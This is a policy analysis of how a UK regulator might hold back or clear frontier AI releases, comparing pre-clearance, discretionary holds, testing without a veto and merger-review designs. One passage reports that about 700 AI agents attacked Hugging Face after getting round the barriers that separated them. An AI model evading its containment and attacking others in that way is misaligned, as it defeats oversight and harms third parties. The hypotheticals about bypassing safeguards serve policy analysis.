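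The framework also leaves a gap before launch, because Anthropic does not require the independent evaluator to finish by then. A developer would publish a system card with each model and a general risk report every six months. If an evaluator found Heron's flaw a month after release, the agency could seek a fine and a ban on the developer's next model, but it could restrict Heron itself only in an extreme case. The agency would need the evidence before release to hold Heron back.

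Restricting the regulator to acting on evaluators' findings would cause a particular difficulty in the UK, where the government has its own testers at AISI. If AISI found a flaw that the private evaluator missed, the regulator could not rely on that finding unless the law recognised AISI as an evaluator. Anthropic's position allows for such recognition, since it would ideally like a government agency to be able to do the evaluators' work.

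### Amodei's November principles

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and "pacing the frontier". Some of them would give officials more power than the June framework would. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that a government agency or an approved third party would have to test models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release under a clear procedure. They could also block training and internal use, whereas the June remedies concerned deployment.

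Amodei also wants officials to be able to stop models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency would set the thresholds, and his essay proposes no specific values for them. The agency would therefore have to decide how much safety is enough for a given capability, which is also a difficulty with pre-clearance.

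Under one of the principles, a developer would automatically have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the agency could extend that period. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. Amodei thus combines case-by-case power over releases with an automatic delay for one internal use.

### The European Commission's power over models

The EU has already legislated for a selective power. Article 93 of its AI Act allows the European Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties or reduce a risk. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

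The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable models) in the EU. Article 93 does not repeat that condition for a restriction or recall, which need only be necessary and appropriate. A provider facing a recall would probably argue that the stricter condition should apply too, since a recall is more drastic. Before making any request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

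The Act also gives the Commission early warning, because a provider must notify it within two weeks after a model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk, or after the provider learns that it will. This may be well before release. But the notice does not start a waiting period, and withdrawal and recall only make sense for a model already on the market. The Commission might be able to stop a planned launch by restricting the model's availability, although the Act does not say so explicitly.

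The Commission has been able to enforce these powers only since 2 August 2026, and it is not publicly known to have used Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Four months is too short to tell whether it will be reluctant to do so.

### The emergency shutdown amendment

Some British parliamentarians want a selective power for emergencies and have tried to add it to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that the bill brings larger data centres under cyber regulation for the first time.

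The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the first version in May 2026, with ControlAI's backing. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the Secretary of State could order a data centre or AI system to shut down if it posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Ministers would have to give as much notice as possible so that an operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. After an incident, the operator could resume only once it had taken steps to reduce the risk and had introduced monitoring. Eleven MPs supported the plan, but the government did not endorse it.

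In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled a version as an amendment in the House of Lords. He stressed that ministers would use the power only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", a spokesperson said, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), adding that blocking access in the UK would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing the models. Even if peers passed the amendment, the government could use its Commons majority to remove it.

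The government's point about other countries is partly right, but it applies to any British power over AI. Ministers could still shut down a dangerous system running in a British data centre, the case ControlAI emphasises. They would have less use for the power before a release, when the evidence of danger is often still limited to test results and argument.

The government has since proposed powers of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment tabled on 19 October would help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a new government clause that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.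 Such a power would weaken the argument that Britain can do little about foreign models. Inspections and tests could also provide the evidence for a hold, but the regulator would need a further power to order one.

Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko has tabled amendments on statutory powers for AISI, while the government is resisting calls for a single regulator. Pressure on ministers may well grow. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports the Prime Minister as saying that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

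### Would the regulator act in time?

The main weakness of a discretionary hold is that an official has to decide to use it. Officials who delay a harmless model will face immediate complaints from the company, its customers and perhaps a minister who wants investment. If they let a dangerous model launch, they may face no criticism for months, and can then say that the evidence was unclear. As the launch date approaches, they will be tempted to ask for one more test and let the launch go ahead.

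Safeguards for developers can make a power to hold releases harder to use. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices leaked in autumn 2026. Under the draft, the US Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, using an independent evaluator's assessment to support its case. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

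The AI blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the US government should stop a model first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible. He adds that the evaluator, chosen by the developer, would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. He thinks the government already has such a power in practice, as its June order against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 showed, but that the power needs a formal procedure and a quick route to court.

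For a hold of a few weeks, thezvi has the better argument. A regulator that must persuade a judge before stopping a launch will often run out of time, and a court can correct a mistaken order soon afterwards. The case for going to a judge first is stronger when the regulator wants a long delay or a permanent ban.

A regulator may also learn of a danger too late, or take too long to decide whether it can act. The CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 and decided only in March 2025 that it had no jurisdiction. OpenAI released several major models in the meantime.

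Disclosure duties help if they apply early enough. Anthropic would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the harm may have happened by then. The EU's notification rule, or 30 days' notice of Heron's launch, would be more useful for a hold. The regulator would still depend on what the developer chose to write. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that companies would find hard to game. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy Californian law and another for real use. A right to test the model would let officials check such reports themselves.

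Fixed triggers deal with hesitation more directly. Parliament could require the regulator to call in any model that completes a serious cyberattack in testing or that an evaluator considers a significant catastrophic risk. An official who did nothing would then breach a legal duty, and a court could order the regulator to act. Developers would also find it harder to claim that the regulator had singled them out.

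But if legislators set the trigger too high, the law itself will prevent holds that are needed. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, after finding a way round the barriers that kept them apart. The leaked bill took its risk threshold from Californian law, and thezvi complains that the attack would not have met that threshold because it did not cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

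A trigger based on capabilities could apply before there were any casualties. But the regulator would need to keep revising it as models and tests changed, and each revision would give companies another chance to lobby for a higher threshold. Parliament could go further and make the hold automatic for any model that met the trigger, so that an official would have to act to let the launch proceed. Officials' hesitation to impose a hold would then largely cease to matter, but the regime would be pre-clearance for those models.

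## The case for compulsory testing without a veto

Pre-clearance and discretionary holds both let officials stop a developer from launching a model. Some people who want governments to test frontier models think officials should not have that power. They would let testers examine the most capable models before release and publish what they find, but the developer would still decide whether to launch. They think companies are more open with testers who cannot punish them, and that bad publicity and lawsuits already give developers good reason to fix dangerous models. They also expect politicians to abuse a veto.

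### Keeping testers separate from enforcers

The argument about openness appears in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper written while ministers were drafting an AI bill. The paper recommends making AISI independent of ministers but not a regulator, because becoming one would undermine its trusted position with industry. It compares AISI to the National Physical Laboratory, which has technical authority but does not regulate anyone. AISI would monitor whether companies met their safety obligations and publish the results, and other bodies would enforce the rules.

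The worry is realistic. An engineer who has noticed something odd about Heron might mention it to a visiting tester if the worst outcome is another week of experiments. If the tester could delay the launch, the company's lawyers would probably want to vet the conversation first. The Ada Lovelace Institute drew almost the opposite lesson from medicines, where the power to stop a sale makes companies supply more safety information. Both effects could be real, because a veto gives a company a reason to complete its paperwork, while trust helps testers hear about problems nobody has written down.

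The Tony Blair Institute's paper does not argue against vetoes. It lists delaying a model's wide release among the possible ways to enforce the rules, and suggests that ministers could impose penalties until a regulator exists. The doubts it raises about delay mostly concern the UK's limited power over foreign developers. Parliament could keep AISI out of enforcement and still give another body a veto, which is close to what the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended in November.

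Separating the two bodies would only partly protect AISI's relationships, though. If a regulator could stop Heron because of what AISI had found, the developer would have reason to be guarded with AISI too. Anyone who values candour above all therefore has some reason to oppose a veto, whoever holds it.

### The risk of political abuse

A chatbot answers questions about elections, wars and the current government, so an official who controls its release could try to influence its answers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, accepts voluntary testing before release but fears that a government with coercive power could hold models "hostage for political concessions". The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that the current US administration, or any future one, could punish a company for a model it considers "too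 woke" or biased.

This is a strong argument against a broad veto for a minister, but a weaker one against a narrow veto for an independent regulator. Much of Cato's complaint is that no statute limits what the US executive can do to AI companies, and that officials need not publish their reasons. A British law could adopt the limits in Anthropic's framework and also require published reasons. Abuse would still be possible, but a company that suspected it could use those limits and reasons to challenge the decision in court.

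### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, is a detailed plan for compulsory testing without a veto. That week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to fund government testing and reject pre-release approvals, as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (2026).

The tester would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart within the US Commerce Department. Congress would first make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and let it hire quickly. Once it had enough expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess what a model could do, how well its safeguards worked and how much risk remained.

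CAISI could then recommend mitigations, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to launch, but would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. An updated model would need a new evaluation only if it crossed a set threshold.

OpenAI wants CAISI to finish within "a defined statutory timeline" but doesn't propose a number of days. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or anything else it needed, the developer could launch without penalty. The plan would therefore delay releases, but only until CAISI finished or ran out of time, whatever the testers found.

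The length of the time limit, which the blueprint doesn't specify, matters a great deal. In a week, testers could do little more than run standard tests, while a three-month limit could delay a launch as long as many pre-clearance regimes would. The blueprint also doesn't say when the testing period would begin. If it began before CAISI had working access to the model, a developer could use up much of it by responding slowly.

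Testing at release would miss models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI proposes covering these through periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organisations. Large developers would also pay for an annual audit of their compliance, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. In return, federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

### What OpenAI has said since June

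OpenAI has since asked for more regulation, but not for a government veto. On 9 September its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He referred Congress back to the June blueprint. He also promised to support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed", so OpenAI might accept a blocking power if Congress proposed one.

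Later that month OpenAI backed part, but not all, of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the measure would require an independent organisation to decide whether a developer's safety protocols were rigorous enough to deal with catastrophic risk.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

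That sounds a lot like pre-clearance, except that no public authority would do the clearing. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the laboratories would agree the standards among themselves, and that the essay gives governments no specific role. The essay also proposes no penalty for breaking the limits and names no one to check compliance. OpenAI now accepts that developers may have to stop at a threshold, but there is no sign that it wants officials to have the power to enforce this.

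### The executive order of June 2026

On the day OpenAI published its blueprint, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a weaker form of testing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, decides which models the framework covers, using a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

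The developer and the government choose those partner organisations together, partly to let them strengthen critical infrastructure before attackers get similar tools. The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, not before the public launch. Just Security, an American legal publication, warns that a model could stay with the government and a few favoured partners indefinitely after a secret designation.

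The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers can decline to take part, whereas under OpenAI's plan they would have to submit their most capable models. (The Center for American Progress argues that the government's later actions made the framework a licence in all but name.)

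Even this voluntary scheme met resistance. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The draft also disclaimed any mandatory authority. The White House had already invited the leaders of five technology companies to a signing ceremony when a few last-minute calls stopped the signing, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). British ministers who chose testing without a veto as a compromise might still face a fight over how long the tests could take.

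### What three American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but no official has to approve a launch.

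New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature's original bill would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law much closer to California's.

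OpenAI counts Illinois's SB 315 as part of the same consensus. The federal duties it bases on the three laws include risk assessments, published safety frameworks, annual audits and incident reports, but it doesn't list a power to stop a release. It also presents CAISI's evaluations as something Congress would add to the state requirements. This suggests that Illinois has no veto either, although a summary by a company that supported the bill is weaker evidence than the text of the law.

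### Dependence on the tester's capacity

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reviewed each provision of OpenAI's blueprint. Its main criticism of the testing plan is that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test models. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could launch if the evaluation ran late, so CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

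The institute also thinks OpenAI has the steps in the wrong order. Testers have not yet agreed how to measure dangers such as loss of control, and the blueprint leaves CAISI to develop the methods later. If Congress overrode state laws first, the US could lose working rules before it had a federal system to replace them. The UK has no equivalent laws to lose, but it would also lack agreed tests.

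CAISI's recent history makes the criticism more pressing. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the agency, which has been renamed, receives $10 million a year and has no permanent leader. One director, hired in April, lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. A government that disliked testing could cut the budget and let the deadlines pass without repealing OpenAI's scheme.

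Britain would start from a better position because AISI's annual budget is about eight times as large. But if several developers launched in the same month, AISI would have to test their models simultaneously or let some go without a full examination.

The agency's troubles also weaken the argument that testers without a veto stay independent. By August it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and officials have since been asked to report informally to a White House office. The agency has no licensing power, yet critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. OpenAI's plan would help a little by making developers publish the results themselves. In Britain, Parliament could give AISI its own legal duty to publish.

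### When a developer launches anyway

Suppose AISI finds Heron's flaw in February, and the developer launches on 1 March without fixing it. Under a British version of OpenAI's plan, the launch would be lawful as long as the developer had published the finding and its response. The developer might argue, perhaps correctly, that few users would discover the wording that defeats the safeguards, or that its monitoring would catch those who did. Supporters of this design can fairly point out that a tester's mistake would not keep a safe model off the market.

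Publicity would put some pressure on the developer. Hospitals might refuse to buy Heron, and investors would ask questions. Companies do sometimes hold back without an order. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". But it also complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and a company has less reason to stop if it expects its competitors to carry on.

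Bad publicity is also a poor defence against deliberate misuse. A report that Heron can attack hospital software would put off hospitals but might attract criminals. AISI would have to leave out details attackers could use, and the developer could then dismiss the published version as vague.

Government purchasing rules might not help either. OpenAI proposes barring US federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. Heron would have undergone one, so such a rule would not exclude it. A British rule would also need to depend on the evaluation's result.

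The Institute for Security and Technology calls liability the hardest part of the blueprint to pin down. OpenAI says developers should remain accountable for severe harms, without blanket protection from lawsuits, but doesn't propose a legal standard. A written warning from AISI would help a harmed hospital prove that the developer knew about the flaw. The hospital would still have to show that Heron caused the damage, and English courts are generally reluctant to make one party pay for a crime that another committed.

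*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, raises the more basic objection that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, when nobody can pay for a catastrophe. It therefore calls for licensing and a legal power to halt dangerous activities. Liability may work well enough for a hospital's repair bill, but the case for regulating frontier models rests mostly on much larger harms.

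If the developer ignored AISI's warning, ministers could ask it to wait, as they can now. If it refused, they would need new powers from Parliament. An emergency bill can pass in a few days, but Heron would be on sale by then. If it were an open-weight model, the bill would come too late to recall it.

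## Designs that combine notification, a short wait and a selective hold

Parliament could choose a middle option between making every covered model wait for approval and making none wait. It could start with a discretionary hold, add a duty to notify, and forbid release for a few weeks after each notice so that officials can look at the model. If a model worried them, they could call it in and extend the wait for that model alone.

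Under this design, every model waits, as under pre-clearance, but a deemed-clearance clause lets most launch after a short wait without anyone making a decision. If Parliament removed that clause, the design would become full pre-clearance. Parliament can also let the regulator act after release under any of these designs.

Two existing laws on company takeovers, one American and one British, combine these parts in different ways.

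### How the US makes large mergers wait

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. In 2026 the requirement generally applies to deals worth at least $133.9 million, according to Steptoe & Johnson's *FTC’s 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds, HSR Filing Fees*. Deals worth up to $535.5 million are exempt if the companies are small enough.

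Under the Act, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, two companies must wait 30 days after filing complete notices before they can complete their deal. If they file on 1 June, the waiting period ends on 1 July. The period is 15 days for a cash offer to shareholders. One of the two agencies takes the case and can end the wait early, let it run out, or send each company a "second request" for documents and data.

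If the agency sends second requests on 25 June, the companies must supply the material and then wait up to 30 more days. If they finish supplying it on 15 September, the second wait ends by 15 October. Slow answers delay the companies' deal, which gives them much the same incentive to produce evidence as pre-clearance would. The agency can get more time only if the companies agree or a court orders it.

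The agency can't refuse permission when the second wait ends. To stop the deal, it has to persuade a federal court to grant an injunction, although some companies give up once they learn that the agency is likely to sue. If the agency lets the deadline pass, the companies may complete the deal but have no guarantee that it is lawful, because the Act lets the agency challenge the merger later.

Companies that break the rules face a fine of up to $53,088 a day. The maximum did not rise in 2026 because the White House budget office cancelled that year's increases in its memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February* mentions a recent penalty of $1.1 million over UnitedHealth's purchase of Amedisys. A year-long violation would cost at most about $19 million, which a large AI developer could easily afford.

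Completing a deal too soon does not make it void under the HSR Act. In a 1990s case described in FindLaw's *Recent Penalties for HSR Non-Compliance*, the FTC secured an agreement to keep the businesses separate until the buyer had filed properly and the waiting period had ended.

### How the UK screens investments

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine takeovers that might threaten national security. The law firm Travers Smith calls the Act a hybrid because some buyers must notify and wait, while others may choose whether to notify. Parliament wrote it to control who acquires sensitive businesses and technology, and it sets no test for whether an AI model is safe to release.

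The compulsory part covers 17 sectors, including AI. A buyer must get a minister's approval before, for example, raising its stake in a covered business above 25%. Once the minister accepts the buyer's notice, the government has 30 working days to call in the deal or tell the buyer that it will take no further action.

A call-in starts another review of 30 working days. Under section 23 of the National Security and Investment Act 2021, the minister can extend this by 45 working days, and any further extension requires a written agreement. The first screening and the full review can therefore take 105 working days, or about 21 weeks. Time the government spends waiting for information it has demanded doesn't count towards these limits. But most deals get clearance within 30 working days, according to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act notifiable acquisition specification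 of qualifying entities regulations*, a consultation response from March 2026.

The minister has a legal duty to decide by the deadline, but the Act does not treat a deal as cleared if the minister misses it. A buyer that hears nothing would have to press the government for an answer or ask a court to require one.

If the buyer completes the deal anyway, the deal is void, and the law treats it as never having happened. Shoosmiths' *National Security & Investment Act (updated)* adds that offenders risk fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher, and up to five years in prison. Buyers who made an honest mistake may still get the deal validated. The minister must either call in the deal or validate it retrospectively within six months of learning about it, and anyone materially affected can also apply for validation.

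Outside the listed sectors, buyers can complete a deal without notifying the government. The minister can still call the deal in for review if they reasonably suspect it has created, or may create, a national security risk. They must usually do so within six months of the government learning of the deal and within five years of the deal taking place. Buyers can also notify voluntarily and get a response within 30 working days of the government accepting their notice.

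During a review, the minister can make an interim order to stop the companies from acting before the decision, as *Part 2 Remedies* sets out. When the review ends, the minister can impose conditions or block the deal without going to court first.

A frontier AI law could copy much of this, but declaring a release void would not retrieve copies of a published model. An AI regulator would have to deter early releases in other ways, and fines based on turnover would deter a large developer more than the American daily penalty.

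The government can also change the list of sectors through regulations. McGrath and Freedman (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*, report plans to expand it from 17 sectors to 19. Similar regulations could move a type of AI release from the voluntary or selective part of a regime to the compulsory part without a new Act.

### A combined design for frontier AI

An AI regime could combine the American law's automatic wait with the British law's power to block a case without a court order. The periods in this version are hypothetical, because nobody has established how long a good examination of a frontier model takes.

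1. The developer sends the regulator its test results, a comparison with its earlier models and its release plan. It also gives the testers working access to the model. A 21-day wait starts once the regulator has all of this.
2. The developer may not release the model during the 21 days, but the regulator can end the wait early.
3. If the regulator has not called in the model by the end of the 21 days, the developer may release it.
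4. The regulator can call in the model on reasonable suspicion of a serious risk. It must give written grounds, such as a large increase in hacking ability, a safeguard that testers have defeated, or a misleading notice.
5. After a call-in, the developer must wait until 45 days after it has supplied the further evidence and access that the regulator asked for. By then the regulator must clear the model, clear it with conditions or order a hold. If it does none of these, the developer may release.
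6. To order a hold, the regulator must show that the release would probably create a serious risk that the safeguards do not control. Each hold lasts up to 90 days. The regulator can renew it if it gives fresh reasons, and the developer can appeal to a tribunal immediately.
7. After release, the regulator can restrict or suspend a hosted model, even if it raised no objection beforehand.

Officials may not yet have run the tests that would prove a release is dangerous, so they can call it in on suspicion alone, just as the CMA can freeze a merger on suspicion.

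Both periods start only when the regulator has what it needs, so a developer that responds slowly delays its own launch.

### Three releases under this design

Suppose the company behind Heron wants to launch Heron Mini, a smaller and cheaper version of a model the regulator has already examined. It files a complete notice on 1 April, so the wait would normally end on 22 April. The testers confirm that Heron Mini is no better at anything dangerous and has the same safeguards. The regulator ends the wait on 7 April, and the company launches the next day.

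Even a week would be too long for some updates, such as a repair to a safeguard that users can bypass. The FTC, with the Justice Department's agreement, can exempt classes of merger that are unlikely to break the law. An AI regulator could similarly exempt security repairs and minor changes.

Heron 2 is a much more capable model. The company files on 3 May and plans to launch on 25 May, the day after the wait ends. On 15 May the testers find that Heron 2 can break into a simulated hospital network that its predecessor failed to breach. The regulator calls the model in on 20 May, citing the increase in hacking ability, and asks for access to a version without safeguards. The company provides access on 30 May, which gives the regulator until 14 July.

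Further tests show that the safeguards stop most but not all attacks. The company fixes the weakness and agrees to offer advanced hacking functions only to security firms it has vetted. The regulator clears Heron 2 on those terms on 1 July, and the company launches on 2 July, more than five weeks late. If the regulator had missed the July deadline, the company could have launched without the conditions, but the regulator could still have suspended the service later.

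The design works much less well for Heron Open, whose parameters the company plans to publish. The company files on 1 September. The testers are busy with another developer's model, so they run only the standard tests, which Heron Open passes because its safeguards block the dangerous requests. The 21 days end on 22 September without a call-in, and the company publishes the model the next day.

In October an outside researcher retrains a copy of the model to remove its safeguards. The retrained copy then gives working instructions for attacks on hospital software. The regulator can order the company to take down its download page, but thousands of people may already have copies.

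### Full clearance for open-weight releases only

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified a gap on irreversible release. Parliament could address it by treating open-weight frontier models as the investment law treats the listed sectors. A developer would need written approval before publishing the parameters, and could no longer treat silence as permission. Hosted models would still be subject to the 21-day wait and the selective hold.

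The regulator should also test Heron Open with its safeguards removed, because anyone who downloads it can try to strip them out. The developer could offer a hosted version first and use several months of experience as evidence when it applies to publish the model. That evidence would help show what people try to do with the model, but not what they could do after retraining it.

Full clearance would put a heavy burden on open development. Researchers and small companies use open-weight models because they can inspect them, adapt them and run them without depending on a large supplier. Developers can often address concerns about a hosted model by improving its safeguards, but they may have no comparable fix for an open one. A refusal could therefore last until the danger eased, perhaps because hospitals had improved their defences.

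The regulator should also consider what people can already download. If several models with the same abilities are available, blocking Heron Open will do little to stop an attacker. This argument can be pushed too far, since each developer could point to the last dangerous release to justify its own. But it is a good reason to judge the risk each model adds instead of refusing every model that might cause harm.

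The rule's limited reach is a bigger problem, because clearance would mostly restrain companies with staff, customers or assets in the UK. Clearance would still be worthwhile if one of those companies was about to publish the first open model with a dangerous ability, because the rule might then delay the release everywhere.

### If the wait becomes a formality

Supporters of pre-clearance will object that most developers could simply file a notice and wait three weeks. According to the FTC's *Merger Review*, a page archived in 2020, the vast majority of American merger cases proceed after the first review. Most of those mergers may be harmless, but a careless review would also let most of them through, so the pattern alone doesn't show whether the review works.

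The FTC has worried about how much it can learn in 30 days. In October 2024 it said that gaps in its merger form had made potentially illegal deals harder to detect, and it introduced a longer form. A federal court in Texas struck down the new form in February 2026. Keeton (2026), in *HSR Process Reversion*, explains that the court weighed an official estimate of $139.3 million in extra compliance costs against the benefits. The court found no evidence that weaknesses in the old form had let through illegal mergers that the new one would have stopped.

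The FTC returned to the old form in March after an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling. The agency can still send companies letters asking for the missing information during the first wait, but answering them is voluntary, according to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Stay on Court Order Vacating New HSR Form* (2026).

An AI regulator could face the same difficulty. To justify asking for more evidence, it might have to identify dangerous models it had missed, but it might have missed them because its evidence was poor. Parliament could avoid some of this trouble by requiring test results and model access in the Act itself and giving the regulator an explicit power to update the list.

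A fuller notice would still leave only 21 days for testing. Merger officials can learn a lot by reading companies' documents, but AI testers have to run experiments, and a standard set of tests might miss an unusual way round a safeguard. The regulator could plan better if developers told it about likely launches months ahead. It could also let a developer withdraw a notice and file again, as merging companies in America sometimes do to give officials more time and perhaps avoid a second request.

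### If call-ins become routine

Supporters of a discretionary hold will have the opposite worry, that the regime could become pre-clearance for every major release without Parliament having voted for it. An official who is unsure about Heron 2 can call it in on reasonable suspicion and gain at least 45 days, while the company bears most of the cost. If a large increase in capability is enough for a call-in, many flagship models will qualify, since developers usually launch them because they are more capable.

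Before the investment law passed, one MP raised a similar concern in a 2020 debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 23*. The MP wanted more clarity about reviews that could last 15 weeks after a call-in, and worried especially about small and medium-sized companies. Large AI developers can withstand delays more easily, but a start-up might run out of money while waiting to launch its only product.

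Written grounds offer some protection, although officials could end up copying the same paragraph into every call-in. Under the investment law, ministers can't call in a deal until they have published a statement of how they expect to use the power, but the Act also says that nothing in the statement limits the power. A developer would get more protection from a rule that required the regulator to name the particular ability or safeguard that worried it and to demand only evidence relevant to that concern.

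American merger law also requires each agency to appoint a senior official, with no direct responsibility for the case, to hear complaints that a second request is too burdensome. The Justice Department has introduced a targeted version of these requests, according to Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*. An AI regulator could adopt both ideas. For example, it could ask only about Heron 2's hacking abilities and let a senior official outside the case reject a demand for unrelated training records.

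Narrow requests can miss dangers too. For example, testers investigating cyberattacks might discover that a model also helps with biological weapons. The regulator should therefore be able to add a ground during the review if it finds new evidence. A new ground should not automatically give it another 45 days, because it could then keep a model waiting by adding its concerns one at a time.

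## Which design lets fewer dangerous models through

If the regulator's reviews were equally good under both powers, it would stop more dangerous models under pre-clearance, because it would examine every covered model. It would also delay many more safe models. The comparison therefore depends on how many releases are dangerous, how well officials can pick them out, how often a review stops them, and how the harm avoided compares with the losses from delay. A short formula combines these quantities, although most of their values are guesses.

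### The formula

Let p be the share of planned releases that are dangerous. Under a discretionary hold, officials call in a dangerous model with probability q and a safe one with probability r. If they review a dangerous model, they stop it with probability s. Stopping a dangerous model avoids harm H, and holding a safe one for review causes a loss of C.

Under pre-clearance, officials review every model, so the dangerous models they stop make up p × s of all releases. Under a hold, they must call in a dangerous model before they can review it, so the share falls to p × q × s. The difference, p × s × (1 − q), consists of dangerous models that officials would have stopped if they had reviewed them.

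Pre-clearance also delays all the safe models, which make up 1 − p of releases. A hold delays only a fraction r of them. The extra delays therefore come to (1 − p) × (1 − r), and each costs C. Pre-clearance does better when the extra harm avoided is larger than the extra cost:

p × s × (1 − q) × H > (1 − p) × (1 − r) × C

Suppose developers plan 40 releases a year and 5% are dangerous, so two are dangerous and 38 are safe. Officials with a hold power call in 60% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones, and a review stops a dangerous model 70% of the time. All these figures are invented. The table shows the average results for a year, with two variations.

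| Regime | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Safe models delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-clearance | 1.40 | 0.60 | 38 |
| Hold | 0.84 | 1.16 | 7.6 |
| Hold, with notification raising q to 0.9 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 7.6 |
| Pre-clearance, with s down to 0.42 | 0.84 | 1.16 | 38 |

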